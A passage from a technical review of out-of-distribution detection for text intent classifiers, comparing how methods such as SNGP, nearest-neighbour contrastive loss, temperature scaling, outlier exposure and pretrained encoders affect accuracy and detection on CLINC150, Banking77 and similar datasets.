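for some constants $0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2$. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. "Turn on the flashlight" and "turn on the Bluetooth" are 3 apart, but the encoder that keeps one number puts them 0 apart, so no positive $L_1$ can satisfy the condition.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) changes the network in two ways. Networks such as BERT consist largely of blocks that add a correction to their input, $x + g(x)$. If $g$ always changes less than its input does, the correction can't cancel the difference between two inputs. SNGP's first change is therefore to rescale the weight matrices during training, which limits how much they can stretch a vector.

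SNGP also replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance grows with distance from the training features. The extended version of the paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), computes the class probabilities as

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda\, v(x)}}\right)$$

where $f(x)$ are the logits, $v(x)$ is the variance and $\lambda$ is a constant, usually $\pi/8$. Far from the training data, the logits approach zero and the variance approaches its maximum, so the probabilities become almost equal.

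Liu, Lin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial two-dimensional data with two known classes and a separate group of OOD points. All the networks classified the known points almost perfectly, but ensembles of ordinary networks were also confident about OOD points far from the training data. With the new output layer alone, uncertainty still largely followed the class boundary, probably because the encoder could discard information it didn't need for the labels. Only the full method produced uncertainty that increased with distance from the training data in every direction.

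On CLINC150, they fine-tuned BERT on the IND queries and averaged over ten runs. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5 | 89.7 | 75.7 |
| Limited weights only | 95.4 | 92.2 | 73.3 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 95.9 | 94.1 | 83.1 |
| SNGP | 96.6 | 96.9 | 88.0 |
| Ten ordinary models combined | 97.5 | 96.4 | 86.2 |

SNGP improved OOD detection much more than accuracy, raising AUROC by 7.2 points and accuracy by 0.1. A 0.1-point accuracy gain can add at most 0.1 points of AUROC, so fewer misclassified IND inputs can't explain the AUROC gain. The Gaussian-process layer alone raised AUROC by 4.4 points even though it lowered accuracy by 0.6.

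The size of SNGP's gain is less certain because the ordinary model it was compared with looks weak. Ouyang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.5% for MSP with BERT on the same dataset, only 1.4 points below SNGP's. Combining ten ordinary models improved detection almost as much as SNGP did and raised accuracy by one point.

The role of distance preservation is also unclear. Liu, Lin and colleagues set the limit on BERT's weights at 0.95, which allows each block to shrink a distance to a twentieth of its size, so the theorem guarantees almost no distance preservation over a dozen blocks. For image networks they set the limit at 6, where the theorem doesn't apply. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, limiting the weights made little difference to OOD detection on images once the network had the new output layer. With CIFAR10 as IND data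 and photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs, AUROC was 96.4% without the limit and 96.0% with it.

The definition is also hard to apply to text because it presupposes a meaningful distance between inputs. "Freeze my account" and "block my account" differ by one word, as do "turn on the flashlight" and "turn on the Bluetooth", but only the second pair clearly differs in meaning. An encoder that preserved every difference in wording equally would be no better at finding unsupported requests than one that preserved too few.

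### How tightly to pack a class

Many detection methods, including supervised contrastive learning, pack each class tightly so that OOD inputs fall into the gaps between classes. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, argue that some OOD inputs instead lie among the examples of a single class. If a class contains two loose groups of requests with an unsupported request between them, pulling the groups together removes the gap that would have made the unsupported request detectable.

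They therefore pull each example only towards its $k$ nearest neighbours of the same class. For an example with features $z_i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z_j \in N_k(z_i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau}}{e^{z_i \cdot z_j/\tau} + \sum_{z_q \in A_i} e^{z_i \cdot z_q/\tau}}$$

where $N_k(z_i)$ contains the $k$ neighbours, $A_i$ contains examples of other classes, and $\tau$ is a constant. The numerator rewards similarity to the neighbours, and the sum over $A_i$ penalises similarity to other classes. More distant members of the same class don't appear, so nothing in this loss pulls them in. Zhou and colleagues add it to the usual cross-entropy and detect OOD inputs with the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely training examples surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

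The table compares their method with supervised contrastive learning. Both use LOF, and the numbers are F1 scores, in percent, for OOD inputs. StackOverflow is a set of programming questions in 20 classes.

| Dataset | Whole class pulled together | Nearest neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| Banking77, half the intents known | 80.4 | 83.6 |
| StackOverflow, half the classes known | 85.0 | 88.4 |

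F1 for the known classes also improved on all three, so looser classes didn't make classification worse. But besides packing classes more loosely, Zhou and colleagues keep a long queue of earlier examples, which gives them many more members of other classes to push away. They credit the queue with some of the improvement on CLINC150.

Varying $k$ with the other settings fixed is a better test of packing. On four datasets, F1 for OOD inputs rose and then fell as $k$ increased, as their argument predicts, but it changed by no more than about 1.5 points. Switching LOF from cosine to Euclidean distance changed F1 by 1.6 points on Banking77 and 1.0 on StackOverflow, so the choice of $k$ mattered about as much as the choice of distance metric.

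A later paper, *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), compared many detectors on the same datasets and found even less benefit from the nearest-neighbour loss. Averaged over three proportions of known intents, F1 for OOD inputs on CLINC150 was 87.8% with that loss and 87.5% with a plain LOF baseline. On Banking77, the scores were 66.0% and 64.6%.

On StackOverflow, the nearest-neighbour method scored 10.3%, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported between 74% and 93%. Plain LOF scored 5.9%, so the problem is probably in the LOF step or its threshold. The comparison that produced these low scores also contains at least one copying error, since its MSP results for StackOverflow are identical to those for CLINC150.

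The concern about packing also arises in a related task, grouping OOD requests into new intents. For this task, *Watch the Neighbors* (Mou, He and colleagues, 2022) keeps variety within the known classes so that the encoder doesn't fit them too closely. Grouping OOD requests doesn't directly test detection, though.

Long training with cross-entropy can lead to neural collapse, an extreme form of packing in which the training examples of each class converge on a single point and the class means spread out evenly around their centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is then $-1/(K-1)$, so the angle is about 93 degrees for 20 newsgroup topics.

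Neural collapse plausibly helps detection but does not guarantee it. If the known classes take up almost no room, even a slight displacement makes an OOD input stand out. However, neural collapse describes only where the training examples go. Both encoders in the flashlight example meet the definition exactly, because A and B each occupy one point and their means lie in opposite directions, yet one encoder allows perfect detection and the other allows none.

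Packing each class's features extremely tightly can also distort some detection scores. Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread within classes, so when that spread is nearly zero, tiny accidental variations in the training features can dominate the score.

The evidence from fine-tuned text classifiers is indirect and mixed. Uppaal and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning clustered the embeddings of newsgroup posts more tightly around their topic centres, a step towards neural collapse. Meanwhile, Mahalanobis distance got worse at detecting text from another source, but better at detecting new classes of news. Neural collapse therefore seems to predict detection poorly unless we also know where OOD inputs fall in the feature space.

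### Feature plots of CLINC150

To see where unfamiliar inputs land, Zheng and colleagues plotted the features of the CLINC150 test queries from the last layer before the output. They used t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together in two dimensions, and compared plain MSP training with entropy regularisation using either altered in-distribution sentences or generated ones.

In every plot, the IND queries formed well-separated groups. With plain training, the OOD queries were scattered around these groups, whereas the regularised classifiers separated the OOD queries from them more clearly, especially when training used generated sentences. All these classifiers had features that separate the known classes, so the plots count against premise 2. The improvement came from a loss term that used other sentences and so added a requirement beyond fitting the labels.

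However, t-SNE can distort the distances between groups and the empty space around them. The plot for plain training probably makes the features look worse than they are, because simple distance to the nearest class had an AUROC of 93.3% on that classifier.

### Where better class features do help

Premise 2 is most plausible when an OOD input differs from the known classes in the same respect that those classes differ from each other. In the flashlight example, "is the flashlight on?" asks for neither action, so one might place it at (0, 0). The encoder that keeps only the first number then places it halfway between the two intents, where it is easy to detect.

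Adding some variation shows how accuracy and detection can then rise together. Let the first number vary around its usual value with standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution, for supported and OOD requests alike. Accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. MSP rises with distance from 0, and its AUROC for requests centred on 0 is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

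A better encoder, in the sense of one with less variation around each intent, has a smaller $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ | Accuracy | AUROC, "is the flashlight on?" | AUROC, Bluetooth requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 63.5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 50% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 50% |

The same improvement in the encoder makes one kind of OOD request nearly always detectable but does not help detect the other. Detection of the first kind keeps improving after accuracy has almost reached its limit, so two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy could still differ noticeably in how well they detect it.

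Same-domain OOD requests often resemble the flashlight question. A bank's classifier must learn small differences between requests about cards and accounts, and a new banking intent is likely to differ from the known ones in similar ways. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on some news classes helped detect other classes from the same source.

The number of classes should also matter. Under neural collapse, the means of $K$ classes span $K-1$ directions, so two sentiment classes would leave one direction in the features, while the 150 intents in CLINC150 would leave 149. High accuracy on CLINC150 is therefore probably stronger evidence about the features than high accuracy on film reviews, and an unfamiliar request can differ from familiar ones along more directions.

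Gulati and colleagues' results partly support this. As the number of known newsgroups rose from 5 to 15, AUROC rose from 72.8% to 81.8% for MSP and from 78.5% to 82.3% for the nearest-neighbour score. On Banking77, increasing the share of known intents from 25% to 75% raised AUROC by only 1.6 points for MSP and lowered it by 0.9 points for the nearest-neighbour score. The OOD inputs and the amount of training data also change in these comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of having more classes.

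Rashwan and colleagues changed the features while keeping the classes the same. Their system combines two frozen encoders and trains a small classifier on top. Its OOD training examples are unrelated questions and artificial feature vectors made by blending the features of two requests with different intents. On Banking77 with half the intents known, they replaced the general version of one encoder with one adapted to unlabelled CLINC150 requests. F1 rose from 70.8% to 90.3% for known intents and from 78.8% to 92.9% for OOD inputs.

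Better features evidently helped with both tasks. But F1 for known intents, unlike in-distribution accuracy, also falls when the system accepts an OOD request as a known intent, so both F1 scores would have risen somewhat even if only detection had improved.

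## What overconfidence does and does not explain

MSP is both a detection score and a probability, and a classifier's probabilities can be too high. One side of the dispute argues that accurate classifiers give more reliable probabilities and therefore detect out-of-distribution inputs better. The other argues that ordinary training makes even accurate classifiers overconfident, including on requests they don't support.

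### The argument from calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, for instance, 80% should be correct. With MSP as the confidence and $\hat{y}$ as the predicted class, perfect calibration means that for every value $c$

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \;\big|\; S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = c\big) = c$$

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation they found in image classifiers. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A classifier that minimised it on unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a classifier with fewer test errors is closer to this ideal and so better calibrated. If low confidence indicates a new class, the more accurate classifier should also be better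 at detecting new classes.

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose 70% of requests with a certain wording belong to intent A and 30% to intent B. Predicting A with probability 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.61, and predicting it with probability 0.9 gives 0.76. But a real training set rarely contains the same sentence many times with different labels. If the sentence occurs once, labelled A, the network can keep lowering its loss by moving A's probability towards 1.

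Accuracy predicts calibration loosely at best, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) trained a small version of BERT from scratch on CLINC150 with several loss functions. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Cross-entropy gave an accuracy of 90.2% and a calibration error of 7.9%. One of the alternatives gave a lower accuracy, 88.9%, but also a lower calibration error, 5.2%.

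The last step, from calibration to detection, is the weakest. Calibration concerns only inputs that have a correct class, so a well-calibrated classifier can have any level of confidence about inputs that have none. The flashlight classifier that ignores the device gets every supported request right. If its confidence is close to 100%, it is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident about Bluetooth requests. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking of supported requests either. A classifier that always gives each of 150 equally common intents a probability of 1/150 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every request the same MSP.

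Low confidence is a reasonable sign of a new class when OOD inputs fall between the known classes, as "is the flashlight on?" did. Where they fall depends on the features, and calibration on the known classes doesn't determine it.

### How training inflates confidence

Cross-entropy rewards higher confidence even after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training data. If all the logits of a training example are $c$ times as large, its loss is

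$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-c\,(f_y - f_j)}\Big)$$

When the correct class $y$ already has the highest logit, every difference $f_y - f_j$ is positive, so multiplying the logits by a larger $c$ always lowers the loss but never brings it to zero. With logits of 2, 0 and 0, and the first class correct, the loss is 0.24. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.036, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0007. Yilmaz and Toraman (2022) also note in *D2U* that cross-entropy implicitly pushes a classifier to give all the probability to one class. Short training and penalties on large weights limit how large the logits grow. So do training examples that the classifier still gets wrong, because very large logits give those mistakes a high loss.

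Zheng and colleagues use this overconfidence to explain why MSP can fail on requests that sound familiar, such as "Turn on the Bluetooth please" sent to a phone without Bluetooth.

The shared pattern "turn on ... please" probably can't cause high confidence on its own. If several intents use it equally often, it should raise all their logits by a similar amount, so none becomes much more probable than the others. Something else in the sentence has to favour one intent, and large logits can then turn a slight difference into near certainty. If the logits of two intents differ by 0.5, the intent with the higher logit gets a probability of 62%. Multiplying both logits by ten raises that to 99%.

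*Revisit Overconfidence for OOD Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from CLINC150. The paper's classifier assigned "please clean the car windows" to a smart-home intent whose examples include "please lock the doors".

Papers on OOD detection often cite two earlier results about overconfidence. According to *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues, 2019), Guo and colleagues observed in 2017 that modern networks are usually much more confident than they are accurate, and Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that ReLU networks can be highly confident far from the training data. ReLU units replace negative values with zero, which makes the network linear over large regions, so its logits and the gaps between them can keep growing as an input moves further away. This growth is less of a worry for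 encoders like BERT, which rescale their features in every layer to keep them within a limited range.

Pretraining seems to reduce overconfidence without removing it. Yilmaz and Toraman cite tests of pretrained encoders by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues to say that the problem is less apparent in transformers, but their own BERT classifier was overconfident about an unsupported question on skating rinks in the South Pacific. In 2025, Rashwan and colleagues still described detection as difficult, even though pretrained transformers had substantially improved intent classification. Even if a much larger language model were perfectly calibrated on questions with a correct answer, it could still be overconfident about requests that fit none of the available answers.

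### Overconfidence and ranking

Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, overconfidence affects it only by changing the order of IND and OOD inputs.

Larger logits can change that order, because their effect on MSP depends on the gaps between all the classes. Suppose a classifier with three intents receives one supported and one unsupported request:

| Request | Logits | MSP | MSP with doubled logits |
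|---|---|---|---|
| IND | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
| OOD | 3, 1.5, −5 | 0.817 | 0.953 |

With the original logits, the OOD request has the higher score, which is the wrong order. Doubling the logits corrects the order without changing either prediction, so detection improves while accuracy stays the same.

The order changes because MSP depends more on the second-highest logit as the logits grow. For the IND request, the other two logits are both 2 below the top one. For the OOD request, one is only 1.5 below and the other is 8 below, too far to have much effect. Doubling the logits also made the classifier more confident about the OOD request, so in this example detection improved as overconfidence increased. Some other logits would give the opposite result. With only two classes, MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number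 cannot change the order.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. To calibrate a classifier, developers choose $T$ so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out IND data. For detection, researchers often set it to 1,000. At such a high temperature,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar{f}}{T}\right)$$

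where $f_{\max}$ is the highest logit and $\bar{f}$ is the average logit. The ranking therefore depends on how far the top logit is above the average. In the example above, the difference is 1.3 for the IND request and 3.2 for the OOD request, so a high temperature leaves them in the wrong order.

Temperature scaling usually improves OOD detection a little on real requests. In *Enhancing the Generalization for Intent Classification and Out-of-Domain Detection in SLU*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150 and got an accuracy of 96.2%, which temperature scaling can't change. A temperature of 1,000 raised AUROC from 95.0% to 96.2%. When 95% of IND requests were accepted, it also reduced the share of OOD requests accepted from 22.0% to 16.5%.

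The effect of temperature depends on the OOD inputs. Shen and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on Snips, a set of voice commands with seven intents, and it reached 98.1% accuracy. A temperature of 1,000 raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.8% for detecting flight queries but lowered it from 87.4% to 83.6% for detecting questions about films.

The improvement on CLINC150 can't come from better calibration. With 150 intents and a temperature of 1,000, a top logit 15 above the average gives an MSP of 0.68%, although the classifier is right 96% of the time. The classifier is extremely underconfident, yet it detects OOD requests better than before.

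Yilmaz and Toraman instead measure how far the whole set of probabilities is from equal probabilities. Their preferred distance is a cross-entropy, which can be written in terms of the logits:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p(y=i \mid x) = \log\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)} - \bar{f}(x)$$

When one class has a much higher logit than the others, the logarithm is close to that logit, so this distance gives nearly the same ranking as a very high temperature. The two methods gave similar results on most of the datasets tested.

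### Training on OOD examples

Entropy regularisation instead lowers confidence by training on OOD examples. Hendrycks and colleagues call it outlier exposure when the examples are real texts from another source. They trained recurrent networks on three datasets, then continued for two epochs with Wikipedia sentences as OOD examples. They weighted the regularisation term so that it would have a negligible effect on accuracy. The AUROC of MSP, averaged over several kinds of OOD text, rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for networks trained on newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for those trained on short questions, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for those trained on film reviews.

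Papadopoulos and colleagues add a term that penalises the squared difference between average confidence on IND examples and training accuracy. They report better detection than with outlier exposure on both images and text. But training accuracy is often close to 100% for a pretrained encoder, so the term could push confidence up even if the classifier makes many more mistakes on new requests.

Yilmaz and Toraman fine-tuned BERT on six datasets, with and without a form of entropy regularisation. The table gives AUROC for three scores from the plain classifier and for the distance score after training on OOD examples. They report F1 for known intents instead of accuracy. All numbers are in percent.

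| Dataset | MSP | $T$ = 1,000 | Distance | Distance, trained on OOD | F1, plain | F1, trained on OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACID (insurance) | 90.9 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 | 80.7 | 86.4 |
| Banking77 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 84.9 | 91.0 |
| CLINC150 | 95.3 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| HWU64 (general requests) | 79.3 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Snips | 95.5 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
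| TOP (mainly navigation) | 74.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.3 |

TOP provides the clearest example of a good classifier that detects OOD inputs poorly. Its plain classifier had the highest F1 of the six but the lowest AUROC. Yilmaz and Toraman tried twelve ways of turning its probabilities into a score, but AUROC stayed between 73.2% and 74.4%, so rescaling was evidently not enough. Training on OOD examples raised AUROC by 24 points and lowered F1 by 0.3.

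This success partly reflects the choice of OOD examples, because those used for training and testing came from the same group of requests labelled as unsupported. A BERT model trained only to separate supported from unsupported requests, without learning any intents, reached an AUROC of 97.3% on TOP. On CLINC150, where supported and unsupported requests both cover many topics, it reached only 85.6%.

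The OOD examples probably explain little of the higher F1 on ACID and Banking77. Two methods that use no OOD data also raised F1 by about 5 to 8 points on these datasets, which suggests that the plain classifier was undertrained.

Rawat, Hebbalaguppe and Vig (2021), in *PnPOOD*, generated their OOD examples. They gave a language model the first two words of an IND text, steered it towards words from other topics, and kept the outputs that lay just outside the IND examples in BERT's feature space. They trained separate classifiers on newsgroups about computers, sports and politics, then tested each on the other two subjects. Entropy regularisation with real posts about science and religion provided a comparison. These are averages of their published results, in percent:

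| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain MSP | 61 | 64 |
| Entropy regularisation, real posts | 61 | 87 |
| Entropy regularisation, generated texts | 62 | 90 |

Detection improved by more than 20 points with almost no change in accuracy. But the classifiers were weak, and the one for computers got fewer than half of its in-distribution posts right.

Rawat and colleagues also report much lower calibration error, but this isn't independent evidence that calibration helps detection. The plain sports classifier had an accuracy of 73%, so overconfidence on IND posts could account for a calibration error of at most 27%, but they report a calibration error of 73%. The calculation probably included OOD posts, for which every prediction counts as wrong. Lower confidence on those posts would then both reduce calibration error and improve detection.

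Training on OOD examples to lower a classifier's confidence on OOD text can also raise its confidence on some of that text. One sports post about a truck's springs contained an email address at apple.com. The computer classifier's MSP for this post rose from 0.65 with plain training to 0.84 with real OOD posts and 0.98 with generated ones. Rawat and colleagues suspect that "apple" and "com" misled the classifier.

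### Changing the loss on known classes

Softmax forces the probabilities of the known classes to sum to 1. Padhy and colleagues replaced it with one-vs-all training, in which the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f_k(x)}}$$

A one-vs-all classifier scores each class separately, so every probability can be low. With logits of −3, −4 and −5, softmax gives the first class a probability of 67%, while one-vs-all gives it 5%. In a distance-based version, the probability of a class is 1 at its centre and falls as the features move away.

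On CLINC150, one-vs-all training changed accuracy from 90.2% to 90.7% and calibration error from 7.9% to 7.8%. The distance version had 88.9% accuracy and 5.2% calibration error. Padhy and colleagues tested detection by mixing in-distribution and out-of-distribution requests and measuring accuracy on those above each confidence threshold. The distance version did better than cross-entropy, especially at low thresholds, but plain one-vs-all training did poorly at high ones. They don't report AUROC for CLINC150.

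Their image results show why this test and AUROC can disagree. On CIFAR10, the one-vs-all distance version had the best calibration of four methods on corrupted images but the worst AUROC for detecting house numbers, at 61.9%, compared with 70.3% for cross-entropy and 89.3% for plain one-vs-all training. It gave low confidence to IND images it misclassified, as a calibrated classifier should, which made them hard to tell apart from OOD images. A distance-based method that kept softmax was badly underconfident, yet its AUROC was 82.6%.

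Shen and colleagues divide the class logits by a number that the network computes separately for each input. During training, this lets confidence vary without the class logits having to grow. For detection, they use the class logits before the division. With BERT on CLINC150, accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.7%, and the AUROC of MSP rose from 95.0% to 96.3%. The higher accuracy can account for at most 0.5 points of the 1.3-point gain in AUROC.

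Yilmaz and Toraman got less encouraging results with a slightly modified version. On Snips, F1 stayed at 98.1%, but AUROC fell from 95.5% with plain MSP to 93.6%. They also tested a loss that enforces a margin between classes. It raised AUROC on HWU64 from 79.3% to 84.3% with almost no change in F1, but on Snips it lowered AUROC from 95.5% to 85.2%, while F1 fell by only 0.3 points.

Wu and colleagues use "overconfidence" both for the error of accepting an OOD request and for the error of rejecting a supported one, such as "can you call me a different name", because the classifier splits its probability between several intents about names. The second error comes from confidence that is too low, so more cautious probabilities would make it worse.

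Reassigned contrastive learning targets intents that a classifier confuses. The method first trains a classifier and finds the pairs of intents that the classifier mixes up. It then trains a new network with supervised contrastive learning, first on those pairs and then on all intents, and finishes with cross-entropy.

With an LSTM and MSP on CLINC150, Wu and colleagues' method raised F1 for OOD requests from 54.7% with cross-entropy alone to 61.7%, and F1 for known intents from 86.3% to 88.5%. Ordinary supervised contrastive learning with the same data augmentation reached 57.0% for OOD requests and 87.9% for known intents. Wu and colleagues don't report AUROC or accuracy without rejection, so some of these changes could come from a different threshold.

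In their error counts, supported requests assigned to the wrong intent fell from 290 to 233, and supported requests wrongly rejected fell from 156 to 122. OOD requests accepted fell from 576 to 542, out of 1,000. Separating the known intents reduced all three types of error, as Zheng and Chen would expect, but the classifier still accepted more than half of the OOD requests.

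## Pretrained encoders as a common cause of accuracy and detection

Comparisons between classifiers often set an older network against one built on a pretrained encoder. Zheng and Chen, for example, compared their CNN's 93% accuracy on CLINC150 with BERT's 97%. A pretrained encoder tends to be better at both recognising intents and detecting unsupported requests, but one advantage need not cause the other. Pretraining could raise accuracy because the encoder already captures that "block" and "freeze" can mean the same thing, and separately improve detection because the encoder also distinguishes many topics that no intent covers.

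If pretraining produces the correlation between accuracy and detection, a developer who switches to a better encoder should improve both. Raising accuracy in some other way, such as by tuning the final layer, may not improve detection.

One way to test this is to divide the models into two groups, older and pretrained. Write $A$ for accuracy, $D$ for AUROC and $P$ for the group. The covariance of $A$ and $D$, which measures how far they vary together, then splits into two parts:

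$$\operatorname{Cov}(A,D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(A,D \mid P)\big]}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid P],\, \mathbb{E}[D \mid P]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

If pretraining is the only link between accuracy and detection, the within-group part of their correlation should be close to zero. If accuracy itself improves detection, the more accurate models in each group should also be better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, as long as their accuracies differ enough for the effect to show.

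### Film-review classifiers with and without pretraining

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained eleven models on film-review sentences from SST-2. It used MSP to detect texts from five other sources: newsgroup posts, image captions, the English half of a translation dataset, and two sets of sentence pairs for logical inference. The table gives averages over the five sources, in percent. FPR95 here is the share of film-review sentences that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the other texts.

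| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6 | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| Averaged word vectors, word2vec | 81.4 | 51.8 | 86.2 |
| Averaged word vectors, GloVe | 80.3 | 64.5 | 76.9 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 60.4 | 85.4 |
| CNN, word2vec | 85.3 | 69.5 | 66.9 |
| CNN, GloVe | 84.8 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| DistilBERT | – | 83.1 | 42.5 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 88.1 | 33.0 |
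| BERT-large | 93.6 | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 | 88.7 | 43.0 |

The correlation between accuracy and AUROC, calculated from published results for the ten models that have both, is 0.78. But about 98% of the covariance comes from the difference between the seven older models and the other three. Among the older models, the correlation is only 0.07, although their accuracies range from 80% to 88%. This is suggestive at best, because seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong relation.

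Hendrycks and colleagues compared word2vec and GloVe, two sets of word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text, in three model designs. In every design, GloVe gave slightly lower accuracy than word2vec but raised AUROC, by 12.7 points with averaged vectors, 11.1 with the LSTM and 3.0 with the CNN. Since the word vectors were the main change, better pretraining can evidently improve detection without improving accuracy.

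Among the pretrained models, accuracy rose by 3.7 points from BERT-base to RoBERTa, but AUROC rose by only 0.6. With the 40-point gap assumed earlier between correctly and wrongly classified inputs, the drop in errors alone would have raised AUROC by about 1.5 points. FPR95 got worse, mainly because of the image captions. To catch 95% of the captions, BERT-base wrongly flagged 22% of film-review sentences and RoBERTa 61%.

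Model size made a small difference. BERT-large was only slightly better than BERT-base, while DistilBERT, a compressed copy of BERT, lost 5 points of AUROC. The amount of pretraining text can't be the whole explanation either, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the training task both matter. BERT's pretraining also shapes the whole encoder, whereas GloVe supplies only a fixed vector for each word, so the rest of the network has to be trained from scratch on the film reviews.

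Zheng and Chen cite Hendrycks and colleagues for the claim that accurate classifiers are better at detection. The paper supports this claim only in that pretrained models did better at both tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues don't measure how accuracy and detection vary together, and they call greater accuracy a "flawed explanation" for the robustness of pretrained models. Their evidence for that remark concerns how well accuracy holds up on new sources, not detection. They also say that higher accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection in image classification, which is why the good results of pretrained text models surprised them.

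### What fine-tuned RoBERTa has that a CNN lacks

Podolskiy and colleagues made a similar comparison for intents. They report no intent accuracies, so nobody can calculate a correlation from their results, but they tested two scores on each network. Changing the score leaves the predicted intents as they are. These are average AUROC values over ten runs, in percent:

| Dataset | CNN, MSP | CNN, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, MSP | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
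|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| ROSTD | 95.2 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| Snips, some intents held out | 93.7 | 87.1 | 95.3 | 97.6 |

RoBERTa was better than the CNN with either score. The largest difference was on Snips, where Mahalanobis distance made the CNN worse and RoBERTa better, though the CNN's results there varied a lot between splits.

Tighter classes don't explain that difference. On the one Snips split that Podolskiy and colleagues examined, the average cosine similarity between a request and the centre of its intent was 0.99 for the CNN and 0.98 for RoBERTa. But the centres were farther apart with RoBERTa. On CLINC150, the average similarity between two centres was 0 for RoBERTa and 0.35 for the CNN.

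They also looked at where Mahalanobis distance gets its signal, using a version that measures every request from the overall mean of the training data. One can rotate the features into uncorrelated directions, ordered from the most variable to the least. The squared distance is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $y_i$ is how far the request lies from the mean in direction $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data in that direction, and $d$ is the number of features. Requests that cluster tightly around $N$ class centres vary mostly in about $N$ directions. With 150 intents and 768 features, that leaves some 600 directions in which supported requests hardly vary, so $\lambda_i$ is tiny there. An unsupported request that deviates even slightly in those directions gets a large distance.

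Podolskiy and colleagues found this pattern in RoBERTa after fine-tuning, but not before fine-tuning or in the trained CNN, so it seems to need both pretraining and labelled data. Supported requests barely differ in the leftover directions, so these directions can't help much in choosing between intents. They resemble the number that marks the device in the flashlight example, which an encoder can keep or lose with no effect on accuracy. This would explain how pretraining can improve detection in a way that accuracy doesn't measure.

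Even this detector had trouble with out-of-scope queries that resembled known intents. On CLINC150, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because the assistant has an intent for sending texts. Some of its worst apparent errors, however, were mislabelled test queries.

### Few examples and closely related requests

Zhang and colleagues focused on such requests and compared only pretrained encoders, fine-tuning five of them with 5 or 10 examples per intent. In each of CLINC150's banking and credit-card domains, they kept 10 intents and held out 5 that closely resembled them. For Banking77, they kept 50 intents and held out 27 at random. They also tested each classifier on the general OOD queries from CLINC150.

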